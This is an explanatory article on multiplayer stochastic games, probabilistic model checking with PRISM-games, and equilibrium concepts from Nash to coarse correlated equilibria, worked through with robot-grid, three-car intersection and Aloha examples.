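# Equilibrium concepts for multiplayer stochastic games and the guarantees they support for autonomous systems

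## What is a stochastic game, and what does it mean to verify one?

A stochastic game is a mathematical model of several decision-makers, called players, who share a changing system. At each step the system is in one of a number of states, and the players choose actions. Their actions and chance together determine the next state, where the players choose again. The players might be robots crossing the same floor, radios competing for the same channel, or an attacker and a defender of a computer network. Shapley (1953) introduced the model in *Stochastic Games* for two players with opposite interests, and Attia and Oliu-Barton describe it in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* as the first general dynamic model of a game.

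Verifying a stochastic game means proving a statement about it, such as "this robot reaches its goal with probability at least 0.95". If the robot were alone, only chance could stop it. When a second robot shares the floor, the result also depends on what that robot does, so the statement must specify which of its behaviors are covered. The statement can cover anything the other robot might do, or only the case where both robots play an equilibrium, which is roughly a set of strategies where no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Software can check both kinds of statement, but the second guarantees nothing if either robot departs from the equilibrium.

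### States, actions and chance

*Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) includes a case study that contains all the parts of the model. Two robots start in diagonally opposite corners of a square grid, and each robot's goal is to reach the other's starting corner. They crash if they land on the same cell.

Formally, a stochastic game has a finite set of players, numbered 1 to $n$, and a finite set of states $S$ with a starting state. In the robot example there are two players, and a state records where both robots are. A 4×4 grid gives 226 states. A 24×24 grid gives 330,626 states and about 23 million transitions between them, which is too many to check by hand.

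In each state $s$, player $i$ has a set of available actions $A_i(s)$. A robot that has not reached its goal can move horizontally, vertically or diagonally, but only towards the goal and within the grid. A player with nothing to do in a state has a single idle action. The players choose simultaneously, without seeing each other's choices, and their choices form a joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$.

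The transition function $\delta$ introduces chance into the game. For each state $s$ and joint action $a$, it gives a probability distribution over next states, and $\delta(s,a)(s')$ is the probability that the game moves to $s'$. In the grid example, the floor has obstacles, so a robot that tries to go north-west instead goes north with probability $q/2$ and west with probability $q/2$. The researchers set $q$ to 0.25. On a 3×3 grid, suppose the robot in the south-west corner tries to go north while the robot in the north-east corner heads diagonally for the centre. They crash if the first robot veers into the centre, which has probability $q/2$, and the second goes where it intended, which has probability $1-q$. The probability of a crash on the first move is therefore $0.125 \times 0.75$, or a little over 9%.

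The last component is a reward structure, which assigns a number $r_S(s)$ to each state and a number $r_A(s,a)$ to each joint action in each state. Despite the name, rewards often represent quantities to be minimized. For example, the total reward measures time if every step has a reward of 1, or counts crashes if the reward is 1 in every state where the robots share a cell.

This describes a *concurrent* game, the general case. A *turn-based* game is a stochastic game in which exactly one player has a real choice in each state, as in backgammon. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is narrower still, since the same player has the choice in every state and everything else is chance. MDPs are the standard model of one agent in an uncertain environment, and they are much easier to solve because there are no other players' intentions to account for.

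### Strategies and objectives

A *strategy* for player $i$ is a rule $\sigma_i$ that maps the history so far (the states visited and the joint actions taken) to a probability distribution over the actions available now. A *stationary* strategy depends only on the current state, though it may still randomise. Stationary strategies are sometimes not enough. For a robot with a ten-step deadline, the best choice from the same cell may be a risky short cut when two steps remain and a safer detour when eight remain.

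A *strategy profile* $\sigma = (\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_n)$ contains one strategy for each player. Once a profile is in place there are no decisions left in the game, only chance, and every finite history has a definite probability. For a history that runs through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_m$ with joint actions $a_0, \dots, a_{m-1}$, that probability is

$$\prod_{j=0}^{m-1} \Big( \prod_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i(h_j)(a_j^i) \Big) \cdot \delta(s_j, a_j)(s_{j+1}),$$

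where $h_j$ is the history up to $s_j$ and $a_j^i$ is player $i$'s part of the joint action $a_j$. The inner product is the chance that the players pick exactly those actions. It is a plain product because each player rolls its own dice, independently of the others. The factor after it is the chance that the system then moves to the next state in the history.

An *objective* $X$ assigns a number to each complete run of the game. Its *expected value* from state $s$ under profile $\sigma$, written $\mathbb{E}^{\sigma}_{s}(X)$, is the average of that number over all runs, weighted by their probabilities. Four objectives are the most common in this field, and *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) defines them as follows. Let $T$ be a set of target states and write $r(s,a)$ for $r_S(s) + r_A(s,a)$.

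- Reaching the target within $k$ steps: $X$ is 1 if the run visits $T$ by step $k$, and 0 if not.
- Reaching the target eventually: $X$ is 1 if the run ever visits $T$, and 0 if not.
- Reward over $k$ steps: $X = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} r(s_j, a_j)$.
- Reward until the target: the same sum, but it stops at the first visit to $T$. If the run never visits $T$, then $X = \infty$.

The expected value of a 0-or-1 objective is the probability of success, so probabilities and expected costs fit in one framework. The fourth objective is infinite on runs that never reach the target. A robot that arrives with probability 0.99 and otherwise wanders forever therefore has an infinite expected travel time, however quick its successful runs are.

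### The guaranteed value

Suppose there are two players and their interests are exactly opposed: player 1 wants the expected value of $X$ to be high and player 2 wants it to be low. This is a *zero-sum* game. The best that player 1 can secure is

$$\sup_{\sigma_1} \inf_{\sigma_2} \mathbb{E}^{\sigma_1, \sigma_2}_{s}(X).$$

For a fixed strategy $\sigma_1$ of player 1, the infimum is the worst result that player 2 can inflict. The supremum is the best of these worst cases over all of player 1's strategies. The corresponding quantity for player 2, $\inf_{\sigma_2} \sup_{\sigma_1}$, is the lowest result it can hold player 1 to. If the two quantities are equal in every state, the game is *determined*, and the common number is its *value*. Determinacy means that it makes no difference which player has to reveal its strategy first, provided that the player doesn't also reveal the outcomes of its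 random choices. The finite games considered here are determined for all four objectives.

Rock-paper-scissors makes a good example, if the players repeat the round after every draw until someone wins. Player 1's objective is to reach the state "player 1 has won" before the state "player 2 has won". Say player 1 picks rock, paper and scissors with probability 1/3 each. Then whatever player 2 does in a round, and however cleverly it uses the history, player 1 wins that round with probability 1/3, loses it with probability 1/3 and draws with probability 1/3. After a draw the situation is the same as before. So the probability $v$ of winning overall satisfies

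$$v = \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3} v,$$

which gives $v = 1/2$. Player 2 can do the same thing, and that holds player 1 to 1/2. The value is therefore 1/2, and a stationary strategy attains it for each player.

If both players had to use deterministic strategies, player 1 could guarantee nothing, since an opponent who knew the strategy would beat it in the first round. Player 2 could not prevent a loss either, for the same reason, so $\sup\inf$ would be 0 and $\inf\sup$ would be 1. The result also depends on the players choosing simultaneously. In a turn-based version, whoever moves second always wins, which is a good reason not to model robots that move at the same time as if they took turns.

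The same idea applies to games with more than two players if we group a player's opponents together. To find what player 1 can secure in a five-player game, we treat the other four as a single opponent who wants only to make player 1's result as bad as possible. The best result player 1 can secure against this opponent is player 1's *guaranteed value*. This value is pessimistic because we assume that the four opponents coordinate perfectly and do not care about their own goals.

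The word "secure" can mislead, because the value is a supremum and sometimes no strategy reaches it. *Beyond Optimality* (Asadi, Brice and Henzinger, 2026) illustrates this with the game of hide-or-run. One player hides behind a rock and wants to get home dry, while the other has one snowball. In each round, the first player hides or runs, and the second waits or throws. The snowball hits a running player but misses a hiding one, who then has a clear way home.

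Suppose the runner runs with a small probability $\varepsilon$ in each round. If the opponent ever throws, there is only an $\varepsilon$ chance that the runner is in the open at that moment. If the opponent never throws, the runner eventually gets home. This strategy therefore succeeds with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, and since $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small, the value is 1. Yet no strategy succeeds with probability 1, because a runner who never runs never gets home, and one who runs with positive probability in some round may be hit if the opponent throws in that round. Asadi and colleagues therefore distinguish two questions that they think researchers have often conflated: whether the value is at least some threshold $\alpha$, and whether some strategy guarantees at least $\alpha$. In hide-or-run with $\alpha = 1$, the value meets the threshold, but no strategy guarantees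 it.

Part of the trouble with hide-or-run is that it can go on forever, with one player hiding and the other waiting. A *stopping game* ends with probability 1 whatever the players do, meaning that it enters a state it never leaves. Shapley's original games were stopping games, because every step carried some probability of termination. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Stochastic game*, every such game has a value, and both players have stationary strategies that attain it. Stopping is sufficient for this but not necessary. Rock-paper-scissors is not a stopping game, since both players could choose rock forever, but it still has optimal strategies.

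Software that handles equilibria over an unlimited time also needs a stopping condition. Kwiatkowska and colleagues use a weaker version, which allows the game to continue forever but requires that, under every profile, it reaches with probability 1 a point after which further play cannot change the outcome of any player's objective.

### Model checking and strategy synthesis

Probabilistic model checking answers questions about such models automatically. The user writes a description of the system, and the program builds every state and transition that the description allows. The user also writes the property of interest in a formal language, and the program calculates whether it holds. A model checker can calculate what happens under the best or worst strategy, whereas simulating two robots many times and counting the outcomes only shows how they fare under the strategies they were programmed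 with.

*Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes verification, which gives a verdict on the property, from *strategy synthesis*, which also constructs a strategy that makes the property true. Synthesis is often more useful to an engineer, because the strategy can serve as the robot's controller. Most of the results in this area come from PRISM-games, an extension of the model checker PRISM that handles both turn-based and concurrent games.

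A verification result applies only to the model. "Whatever the other robot does" covers exactly the actions that the model gives that robot. In the grid example, each robot can only move towards its goal, so the proof doesn't cover a robot that breaks down in the middle of the floor or turns round. The calculation also assumes that the transition probabilities are exactly right, which He and Parker consider unrealistic for many systems, particularly when the probabilities are estimated from data.

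### Three questions about two robots

The property language of PRISM-games builds on rPATL, short for probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic with rewards. rPATL adds probabilities and rewards to ATL, a logic for statements about what a group of players can bring about. *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems* gives an early example, which is to check whether nodes 1 and 2 can make a network protocol finish within 45 seconds, with probability at least 0.95, no matter how nodes 3 and 4 behave. The 2020 work on concurrent games added formulas about equilibria, which one can read aloud from left to right. Here are three about the robots on the grid.

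The first is

$$\langle\langle rbt_2 \rangle\rangle\, \mathrm{R}^{crash}_{\le 1.5}\,[\,\mathrm{F}\; goal_2\,].$$

The double angle brackets mean "robot 2 has a strategy such that, whatever everyone else does". $\mathrm{R}^{crash}$ is the expected total of the reward that counts crashes, and $\mathrm{F}\; goal_2$ (F for "finally") means that the counting stops when robot 2 reaches its goal. The formula therefore means that robot 2 can keep its average number of crashes on the way to its goal to at most 1.5, however robot 1 behaves. Because runs that never reach the goal are given an infinite total, the formula also implies that robot 2 reaches its goal with probability 1.

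The second is

$$\langle\langle rbt_1 : rbt_2 \rangle\rangle_{\max \ge 2}\,\big(\mathrm{P}[\,\mathrm{F}\; goal_1\,] + \mathrm{P}[\,\neg crash\; \mathrm{U}^{\le 10}\; goal_2\,]\big).$$

The colon separates two players, each with its own objective. Robot 1 wants to reach its goal eventually. Robot 2 wants to avoid a crash until (U) it reaches its goal, and to get there within 10 steps. The formula is true if the robots have an equilibrium, chosen to maximize the sum of their probabilities of success, in which that sum is at least 2. A probability cannot exceed 1, so a sum of 2 means that both robots succeed with probability 1. A lower threshold would be less informative about each robot, since a sum of 1.5 could mean 0.75 for each, or 1 for one and 0.5 for the other.

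In the third, the user asks for a number instead of a yes or no:

$$\langle\langle rbt_1 \rangle\rangle\, \mathrm{P}_{\max=?}\,[\,\neg crash\; \mathrm{U}^{\le 10}\; goal_1\,].$$

Suppose robot 1's objective is to reach its goal within 10 steps without a crash. Its guaranteed value for that objective, the $\sup\inf$ from before, is the highest probability of success it can ensure no matter what robot 2 does.

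The hide-or-run problem has a small effect here. Kwiatkowska and colleagues define a formula like $\langle\langle C \rangle\rangle \mathrm{P}_{\ge q}$ as true when the group $C$ has a strategy that achieves at least $q$ whatever the other players do. They decide whether it is true by computing the value and comparing it with $q$. In hide-or-run with $q = 1$, the comparison succeeds although no such strategy exists. This mismatch can only occur when $q$ equals the value. A strategy does exist for any lower threshold, so the mismatch is more a flaw in the wording of the guarantee than a practical danger.

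The difference between the crash formula and the equilibrium formula is much larger, and it is visible in their definitions. The crash formula is true if

$$\exists \sigma_2\; \forall \sigma_1:\; \mathbb{E}^{\sigma_1,\sigma_2}(X) \le 1.5.$$

Robot 1's strategy stands behind a "for all". Robot 1 can be hostile, broken in some way that the model allows, or the work of a rival company, and the bound still holds so long as robot 2 plays its part. The equilibrium formula is true if

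$$\exists (\sigma_1^*, \sigma_2^*) \text{ in equilibrium}:\; \mathbb{E}^{\sigma_1^*,\sigma_2^*}(X_1) + \mathbb{E}^{\sigma_1^*,\sigma_2^*}(X_2) \ge 2.$$

Here "there exists" applies to both strategies, and the number 2 holds only for that pair. The "for all" in the definition of equilibrium means that robot 1 would not improve its *own* result by switching to any other strategy. It does not limit what happens to robot 2 if robot 1 switches anyway.

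Kwiatkowska and colleagues computed the probability that robot 1 eventually reaches its goal without a crash under both readings. Against a second robot that may do anything in the model, robot 1 can guarantee a probability of about 0.9116 on a 5×5 grid, 0.9392 on a 10×10 grid and 0.9581 on a 20×20 grid. In equilibrium, both robots succeed with probability 1 on every grid of size 4×4 or larger, because neither has a time limit and they can keep out of each other's way. The difference of almost nine percentage points on the 5×5 grid depends on robot 2 keeping out of the way. If it does not, robot 1 is not automatically guaranteed 0.9116 either, since that guarantee requires a cautious strategy that robot 1 may not be playing.

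## What does each equilibrium concept require of the agents?

The equilibrium formula for the two robots refers to a pair of strategies "in equilibrium". So far this has meant, roughly, that neither robot gains by changing its own strategy alone. Game theorists have several exact definitions along these lines, which differ in the changes of strategy they consider and in whether the agents may share a source of random signals. The same agents with the same goals can get very different results under different definitions.

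*Correlated Equilibria and Fairness in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with an example in which three cars reach an intersection at the same moment, and each can proceed or yield. Car 2's path crosses those of cars 1 and 3, which can safely cross together. Car 2 has the right of way over car 1, and car 3 has it over car 2. A car that crosses safely receives 5, and a car that yields receives −5, or −10 if all three yield. In a crash, the car with the right of way receives −100 and the car that should have yielded receives −1000.

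| Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 | Payoff to car 1 | Payoff to car 2 | Payoff to car 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| proceed | proceed | proceed | −1000 | −1000 | −100 | −2100 |
| proceed | proceed | yield | −1000 | −100 | −5 | −1105 |
| proceed | yield | proceed | 5 | −5 | 5 | 5 |
| proceed | yield | yield | 5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| yield | proceed | proceed | −5 | −1000 | −100 | −1105 |
| yield | proceed | yield | −5 | 5 | −5 | −5 |
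| yield | yield | proceed | −5 | −5 | 5 | −5 |
| yield | yield | yield | −10 | −10 | −10 | −30 |

The cars choose once and then the game is over, so a strategy here is just a probability of proceeding.

### Nash equilibrium

A strategy profile $\sigma^*$ is a *Nash equilibrium* from state $s$ if, for every player $i$ and every strategy $\sigma_i$ that player could use instead,

$$\mathbb{E}^{\sigma^*}_s(X_i) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}^{\sigma^*_{-i},\,\sigma_i}_s(X_i).$$

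Here $\sigma^*_{-i}$ stands for the strategies of everyone except $i$, which stay fixed. If $X_i$ is a cost, the inequality is reversed.

Two rows of the table are Nash equilibria. If cars 1 and 3 proceed and car 2 yields, the payoffs are (5, −5, 5). Car 2 would lower its payoff from −5 to −1000 by proceeding, and either of the others would lower its payoff from 5 to −5 by yielding. If instead car 2 proceeds and the others yield, the payoffs are (−5, 5, −5), and again any car that switches alone does worse.

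There is also a third equilibrium, in which car 1 always yields while cars 2 and 3 randomise. Write $q_2$ and $q_3$ for their probabilities of proceeding. Car 3 is only willing to randomise if proceeding and yielding give it the same expected payoff:

$$5 - 105\,q_2 = -10 + 5\,q_2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q_2 = \tfrac{3}{22} \approx 0.1364.$$

The same condition for car 2 is

$$5 - 1005\,q_3 = -10 + 5\,q_3, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q_3 = \tfrac{3}{202} \approx 0.0149.$$

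The expected payoffs are about (−9.25, −9.93, −9.32). Cars 2 and 3 crash if both proceed, which happens with probability $0.1364 \times 0.0149$, or about 0.2%. Every car does worse here than in either of the other two equilibria, yet no car can do better by changing its strategy alone. Oddly, each car's probability of proceeding depends on the *other* car's payoffs. Car 3 almost never proceeds because car 2 would lose a thousand points in a crash.

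These three are the only Nash equilibria. If car 1 randomised, car 2 would have to proceed with a probability between 1% and 1.5% to keep car 1 indifferent. But car 3 would then do best to always proceed, and car 2 to always yield, so car 1 cannot randomise in equilibrium. If car 1 always proceeds, car 2 yields and car 3 proceeds, which is the first equilibrium.

The definition doesn't explain why the cars would play any of these. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) points out that the usual justification looks circular, since player 1 plays its part only because it expects player 2 to do so, and player 2 reasons the same way about player 1. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) identifies what knowledge among the players would be enough for a Nash equilibrium. In the simplest case, every player knows its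 own payoffs and the others' strategies, and maximizes its own expected payoff, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium almost by definition.

The conditions are more demanding if the players don't randomize and the probabilities are instead their beliefs about each other's choices. With two players, it is enough that both know the payoffs, know that the other is rational, and know what the other believes. With three or more, the players also need a common prior, which means that their beliefs differ only because they have received different information. Their beliefs must also be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. One reason is that cars 1 and 3 at the intersection may disagree about how likely car 2 is to proceed, in which case there is no single number $q_2$. But Aumann and Brandenburger also give an example where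 the players agree about each other and the two-player conditions still don't suffice. All of these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can reach an equilibrium by chance without knowing anything.

### ε-Nash equilibrium

An *ε-Nash equilibrium* tolerates small gains:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\sigma^*}_s(X_i) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}^{\sigma^*_{-i},\,\sigma_i}_s(X_i) - \varepsilon \quad\text{for every } i \text{ and } \sigma_i.$$

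An ε-Nash equilibrium assumes that agents won't change their strategy for a gain of ε or less. This relaxation is useful in games like hide-or-run, where the runner has no optimal strategy. If the runner runs with probability ε in each round, that strategy forms an ε-Nash equilibrium with any strategy of the opponent, because neither player can gain more than ε by switching.

The tolerance applies to each player's *own* payoff, so an ε-Nash equilibrium can allow events that matter a great deal to someone else. Suppose that, in the crash-free equilibrium where cars 1 and 3 proceed, car 2 proceeds with probability 0.001 instead of never. This lowers car 2's average payoff by $995 \times 0.001$, which is just under 1, so the profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium for ε = 1. The cars now crash once in a thousand encounters, even though an ε of 1 seems negligible on a payoff scale that goes down to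 −1000.

### Threats that nobody would carry out

Now suppose that car 1 has stopped permanently and that car 3 sees car 2's move before choosing its own. In one Nash equilibrium, car 3 proceeds whatever car 2 does, so car 2 yields. Car 2 gets −5 but would get −1000 by proceeding, and car 3 gets 5, its best possible result.

But the equilibrium depends on car 3's threat not to yield. If car 2 did enter the intersection, car 3 would yield, because its payoff is −5 for yielding and −100 for a crash. The Nash condition doesn't rule out the threat, because car 2 never enters, so car 3's plan for that case doesn't affect its payoff.

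A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* has to remain a Nash equilibrium after every history $h$, including those that the profile itself would never produce:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\sigma^*}_h(X_i) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}^{\sigma^*_{-i},\,\sigma_i}_h(X_i) \quad\text{for every } h,\ i \text{ and } \sigma_i,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_h$ is the expected value when play continues from $h$. At the intersection, this leaves only the profile in which car 3 proceeds if car 2 has yielded and yields if car 2 has proceeded. Car 2 then proceeds and receives 5. The stricter definition has reversed the outcome.

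The equilibrium formulas of PRISM-games use subgame-perfect equilibria, although Kwiatkowska and colleagues define them with a condition on every state instead of every history. The two definitions are equivalent for stationary strategies and objectives without a deadline.

Subgame perfection assumes that an agent decides afresh at every point and drops any plan that no longer benefits it. This may not be true of machines. If car 3 runs a fixed controller that proceeds regardless, and nobody can override it, then its threat is credible and car 2 should yield. Subgame perfection would wrongly rule out this outcome, because car 3's behavior was fixed earlier, when somebody programmed it.

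### Strategies without memory

A *Markov perfect equilibrium* is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in stationary strategies, so each agent looks only at the current state. The literature on this concept mostly uses *discounted* rewards, in which a reward received $t$ steps from now counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value, with $\gamma$ below 1. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, write player $i$'s value from state $s$ under a stationary profile $\pi$ as

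$$V_i^{\pi}(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_s\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, r_i(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

The profile is a Markov perfect equilibrium if no player can raise $V_i^{\pi}(s)$ in any state $s$ by changing its own strategy. Daskalakis and colleagues also define a weaker stationary equilibrium, which only has to hold on average over the possible starting states, so it can prescribe foolish behavior in states that play never reaches.

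To check whether a stationary profile is an equilibrium, it is enough to consider stationary deviations. If the other players react only to the current state, they are effectively part of player $i$'s environment, and player $i$ faces an MDP. An agent gains nothing from memory in a discounted MDP, so no player can gain by deviating from a Markov perfect equilibrium, even with a strategy that uses the whole history.

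Requiring stationary strategies excludes some sensible arrangements. Suppose the three cars meet at the intersection every morning. They could take turns, with cars 1 and 3 proceeding on odd days and car 2 on even days. This is subgame-perfect, since each day's play is an equilibrium by itself and nobody's later behavior depends on what happens today. Each car's payoff averages 0 over any two consecutive days. Stationary strategies don't allow this, because the state is the same every morning, so each car's probability of proceeding must be too. Only the three equilibria of the single encounter remain. An engineer who wants to allow turn-taking has to add "whose turn it is" to the state.

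### Correlated equilibrium

The cars can get the same result in a single encounter if they all see the same fair coin. On heads cars 1 and 3 proceed, and on tails car 2 does. Each car has an expected payoff of 0 and there are no crashes. No ordinary strategy profile can produce this behavior, because each player in it randomizes independently. If each car tossed its own coin, each would still proceed half the time, but car 2 would collide with at least one other car with probability $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac34$, or 37.5%.

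A *correlated equilibrium* makes this idea precise. A signal recommends an action to each player, and $p(a)$ is the probability that the recommendations add up to the joint action $a$. In a one-shot game with payoffs $u_i$, the distribution $p$ is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every pair of its actions $a_i$ and $a_i'$,

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_i, a_{-i})\,\big[\,u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i', a_{-i})\,\big] \;\ge\; 0.$$

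The sum runs over the recommendations the other players may have received. If we divide it by the probability that $i$ hears $a_i$, we get the average advantage of obeying over switching to $a_i'$, given what $a_i$ reveals about the other players' recommendations.

Three cars with two actions each give eight probabilities and six of these inequalities. For the fair coin, the left-hand side for car 3 when it is told to yield is $\tfrac12 \times (-5 + 100) = 47.5$. The other five left-hand sides lie between 5 and 497.5, so every car strictly prefers to obey. Correlated equilibria are much easier to compute than Nash equilibria because these inequalities are linear in $p$, whereas the Nash condition involves products of the players' separate probabilities.

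The coin only mixes two Nash equilibria. Aumann notes that every such mixture is a correlated equilibrium, but there are other correlated equilibria, and he gives an example in a version of the game of chicken. If both players give way, each gets 6. If only one gives way, it gets 2 and the other gets 7. If neither does, both get 0. The symmetric Nash equilibrium gives each player 4⅔. In Aumann's correlated equilibrium, a signal chooses with equal probability among the three outcomes in which at least one player gives way, and each player sees only its own recommendation.

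A player that hears "give way" knows that the other is equally likely to have heard either recommendation. Obeying has an expected payoff of $(6+2)/2 = 4$ and disobeying $(7+0)/2 = 3.5$, so the player obeys. A player that hears "go" knows that the other will give way, so it also obeys. Each player averages 5, and no mixture of Nash equilibria gives both players that much.

This only works if the recommendations are private. If the first player could see that both had been told to give way, it would go instead and get 7 rather than 6. A public coin is enough at the intersection because each of the two outcomes is already a Nash equilibrium. *Quantum Correlated Equilibria in Classical Complete Information Games* (2011) describes the general setup as requiring a trusted device, a distribution that the players know, and a private suggestion for each player.

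*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) describes a correlated equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium of a larger game, the original game extended with signals to the players. The device that sends the signals, such as a traffic light, therefore belongs in an engineer's model of the system. Someone has to build and maintain it, and an attacker who can make it show green to two crossing cars can cause agents that obey it to crash.

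Aumann offers another interpretation that needs no device. Suppose the players have a common prior and it is common knowledge that each one maximizes its expected payoff given its information. Then, for an outside observer who doesn't know what the players have learned, the distribution of their choices is a correlated equilibrium. The probabilities express only uncertainty about what the players will do, since no player randomizes.

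The common prior is essential to this result. If players may hold unrelated beliefs, almost any outcome is possible. Aumann gives a zero-sum game in which sensible players would settle on payoffs of 1 and −1. With different priors, both players can be rational and each expect to win 3.

### Coarse correlated equilibrium

In a correlated equilibrium an agent hears its recommendation and then decides whether to follow it. In a *coarse correlated equilibrium* it has to decide beforehand. Either it signs up to obey every recommendation, or it opts out and picks an action without seeing any. The condition is that opting out doesn't pay:

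$$\sum_{a} p(a)\,u_i(a) \;\ge\; \sum_{a} p(a)\,u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) \quad\text{for every } i \text{ and } a_i'.$$

Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference between a coarse correlated equilibrium and a correlated equilibrium. Suppose a device picks rock, paper or scissors with equal probability and recommends the same choice to both players, so that they always draw if they follow it. A player who decides to ignore the device before hearing its recommendation faces an opponent who is equally likely to play any of the three, so it cannot expect to do better than a draw. The distribution is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player who hears "rock" knows that the other player has heard "rock" too, and can win by switching to paper.

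Because each of the three cars has only two actions, their coarse correlated equilibria are the same as their correlated equilibria. A car that opts out and always proceeds behaves differently from an obedient car only when the recommendation is to yield, so both equilibrium conditions compare the same payoffs.

Coarse correlated equilibrium suits agents that cannot reconsider, such as a drone whose operator has signed it up to a traffic service for the season. *Learning Correlated Equilibria in Mean-Field Games* (2022) describes it using a mediator whose services are worth using *on average*. This condition is too weak for an agent that can look at each recommendation and refuse it.

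### Which concepts contain which

Every Markov perfect equilibrium is subgame-perfect, and every subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the recommendations happen to be independent. Ignoring a recommendation altogether is one way to disobey it, so every correlated equilibrium is also coarse correlated:

$$\text{Markov perfect} \subseteq \text{subgame-perfect} \subseteq \text{Nash} \subseteq \text{correlated} \subseteq \text{coarse correlated}.$$

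A Nash equilibrium is also an ε-Nash equilibrium for every ε. A correlated equilibrium that puts all its probability on one joint action is a Nash equilibrium, because the recommendation contains no information.

Even the weakest concept in the chain gives each player at least the value it can guarantee itself. A player could opt out and secure that value with its most cautious strategy, but in equilibrium it can't gain by opting out, so obeying must be worth at least as much. For an ε-Nash equilibrium, this lower bound is reduced by ε.

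### Signals in a game with many states

In a game with many steps, we also have to specify when the signals arrive and what they may depend on. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, study a device that draws a fresh joint action at every visit to a state $s$, always from the same distribution $\pi(\cdot \mid s)$. A player who deviates chooses its own actions independently, while the others keep following their part of $\pi$. The profile $\pi$ is a *perfect* Markov coarse correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by deviating, whatever the starting state, and a non-perfect one if no player can gain on average over the starting states. Markov perfect equilibria are the special case of the perfect version where $\pi$ is a product of independent strategies in every state.

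Alternatively, the players could share a single random seed at the start, which picks a complete stationary strategy for each of them. After that they need no signals. But Farina and colleagues point out that this is not a *Markov* equilibrium, because the seed links the players' behavior across states and across visits to the same state. For example, if car 2 has priority at the first intersection, the seed may also give it priority at every later one.

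A device that draws from $\pi(\cdot \mid s)$ needs access to the state. Solan (2000), in *Rationality and Extensive Form Correlated Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, considers a device that needs less information. It sends each player a private signal at every step, and the signal may depend on earlier signals but not on anything the players do. Solan and Vieille, in *Correlated Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, call such devices autonomous and compare them with stationary devices, which draw from the same distribution at every step, regardless of past signals.

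Solan proves that letting the agents communicate with each other or with the autonomous device adds no new equilibrium payoffs. The result covers only payoffs, and it assumes that the agents can work out from the common history how to respond to each signal.

### Choosing among equilibria

The three cars have three Nash equilibria and infinitely many correlated ones, so a tool that reports a single equilibrium value needs a rule for choosing among them. A *social-welfare equilibrium* has the largest sum of expected values, $\sum_i \mathbb{E}(X_i)$, among all equilibria of the same type (Nash or correlated). A *social-fairness equilibrium* has the smallest gap between the best-off and the worst-off player, $\max_i \mathbb{E}(X_i) - \min_i \mathbb{E}(X_i)$. When the values are costs, a social-welfare equilibrium has the smallest sum.

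Kwiatkowska and colleagues apply both rules to the three cars:

| | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 | Sum | Crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare equilibrium, Nash or correlated | 5 | −5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Fair Nash equilibrium | −9.25 | −9.93 | −9.32 | −28.50 | about 0.2% |
| Fair correlated equilibrium | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With or without signals, the welfare rule selects the outcome in which car 2 always waits, because no row of the payoff table sums to more than 5. In the fair Nash equilibrium, cars 2 and 3 randomise. Its gap is only 0.67, compared with 10 in the other two Nash equilibria, because all the cars are almost equally badly off. It is also the only one of the three with any risk of a crash. With a shared signal, fairness reduces the total payoff by much less. The cars are treated equally, and their total is 5 lower than in the welfare equilibrium.

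The fairness rule alone doesn't single out the coin toss. Suppose the signal tells all three cars to yield half the time, and otherwise uses the coin toss as before. Each car's expected payoff is then −5. Obeying is still better, because a car told to yield still runs too high a risk of a collision if it proceeds. The gap is again zero, so by the definition this equilibrium is as fair as the one that gives everyone 0. A designer who wants the equilibrium with the higher payoffs needs another rule to choose it.

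Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention another notion of fairness from earlier research, which is to maximize the worst-off player's payoff. By this rule, the fair Nash equilibrium, whose worst payoff is −9.93, is worse than either of the others, whose worst payoff is −5. Only the coin toss is best among the correlated equilibria. The payoffs of cars 1 and 2 never add up to more than 0 in any row, so the two cars cannot both do better than 0, and only the coin toss gives all three cars at least 0. Maximizing the worst payoff seems the better rule at this intersection.

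In a larger model, a fair equilibrium was almost as efficient as the welfare-optimal one. Kwiatkowska and colleagues modeled users who each want to send one packet over a shared channel, using the Aloha protocol. If $k$ users transmit in the same time slot, each succeeds with probability $q/k$, and a user who fails waits a random number of slots. In the welfare equilibrium the users send one after another in a fixed order, so the last one always has the longest expected wait. In the fair correlated equilibrium a shared signal decides who sends next, choosing uniformly at first and later favoring users who have had fewer chances to send. All users then have the same expected time, and the total is within 2% of the welfare optimum. Without a signal, two users can have equal expected times only if each decides at random whether to transmit. They then sometimes collide, which moves the total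 further from the optimum.

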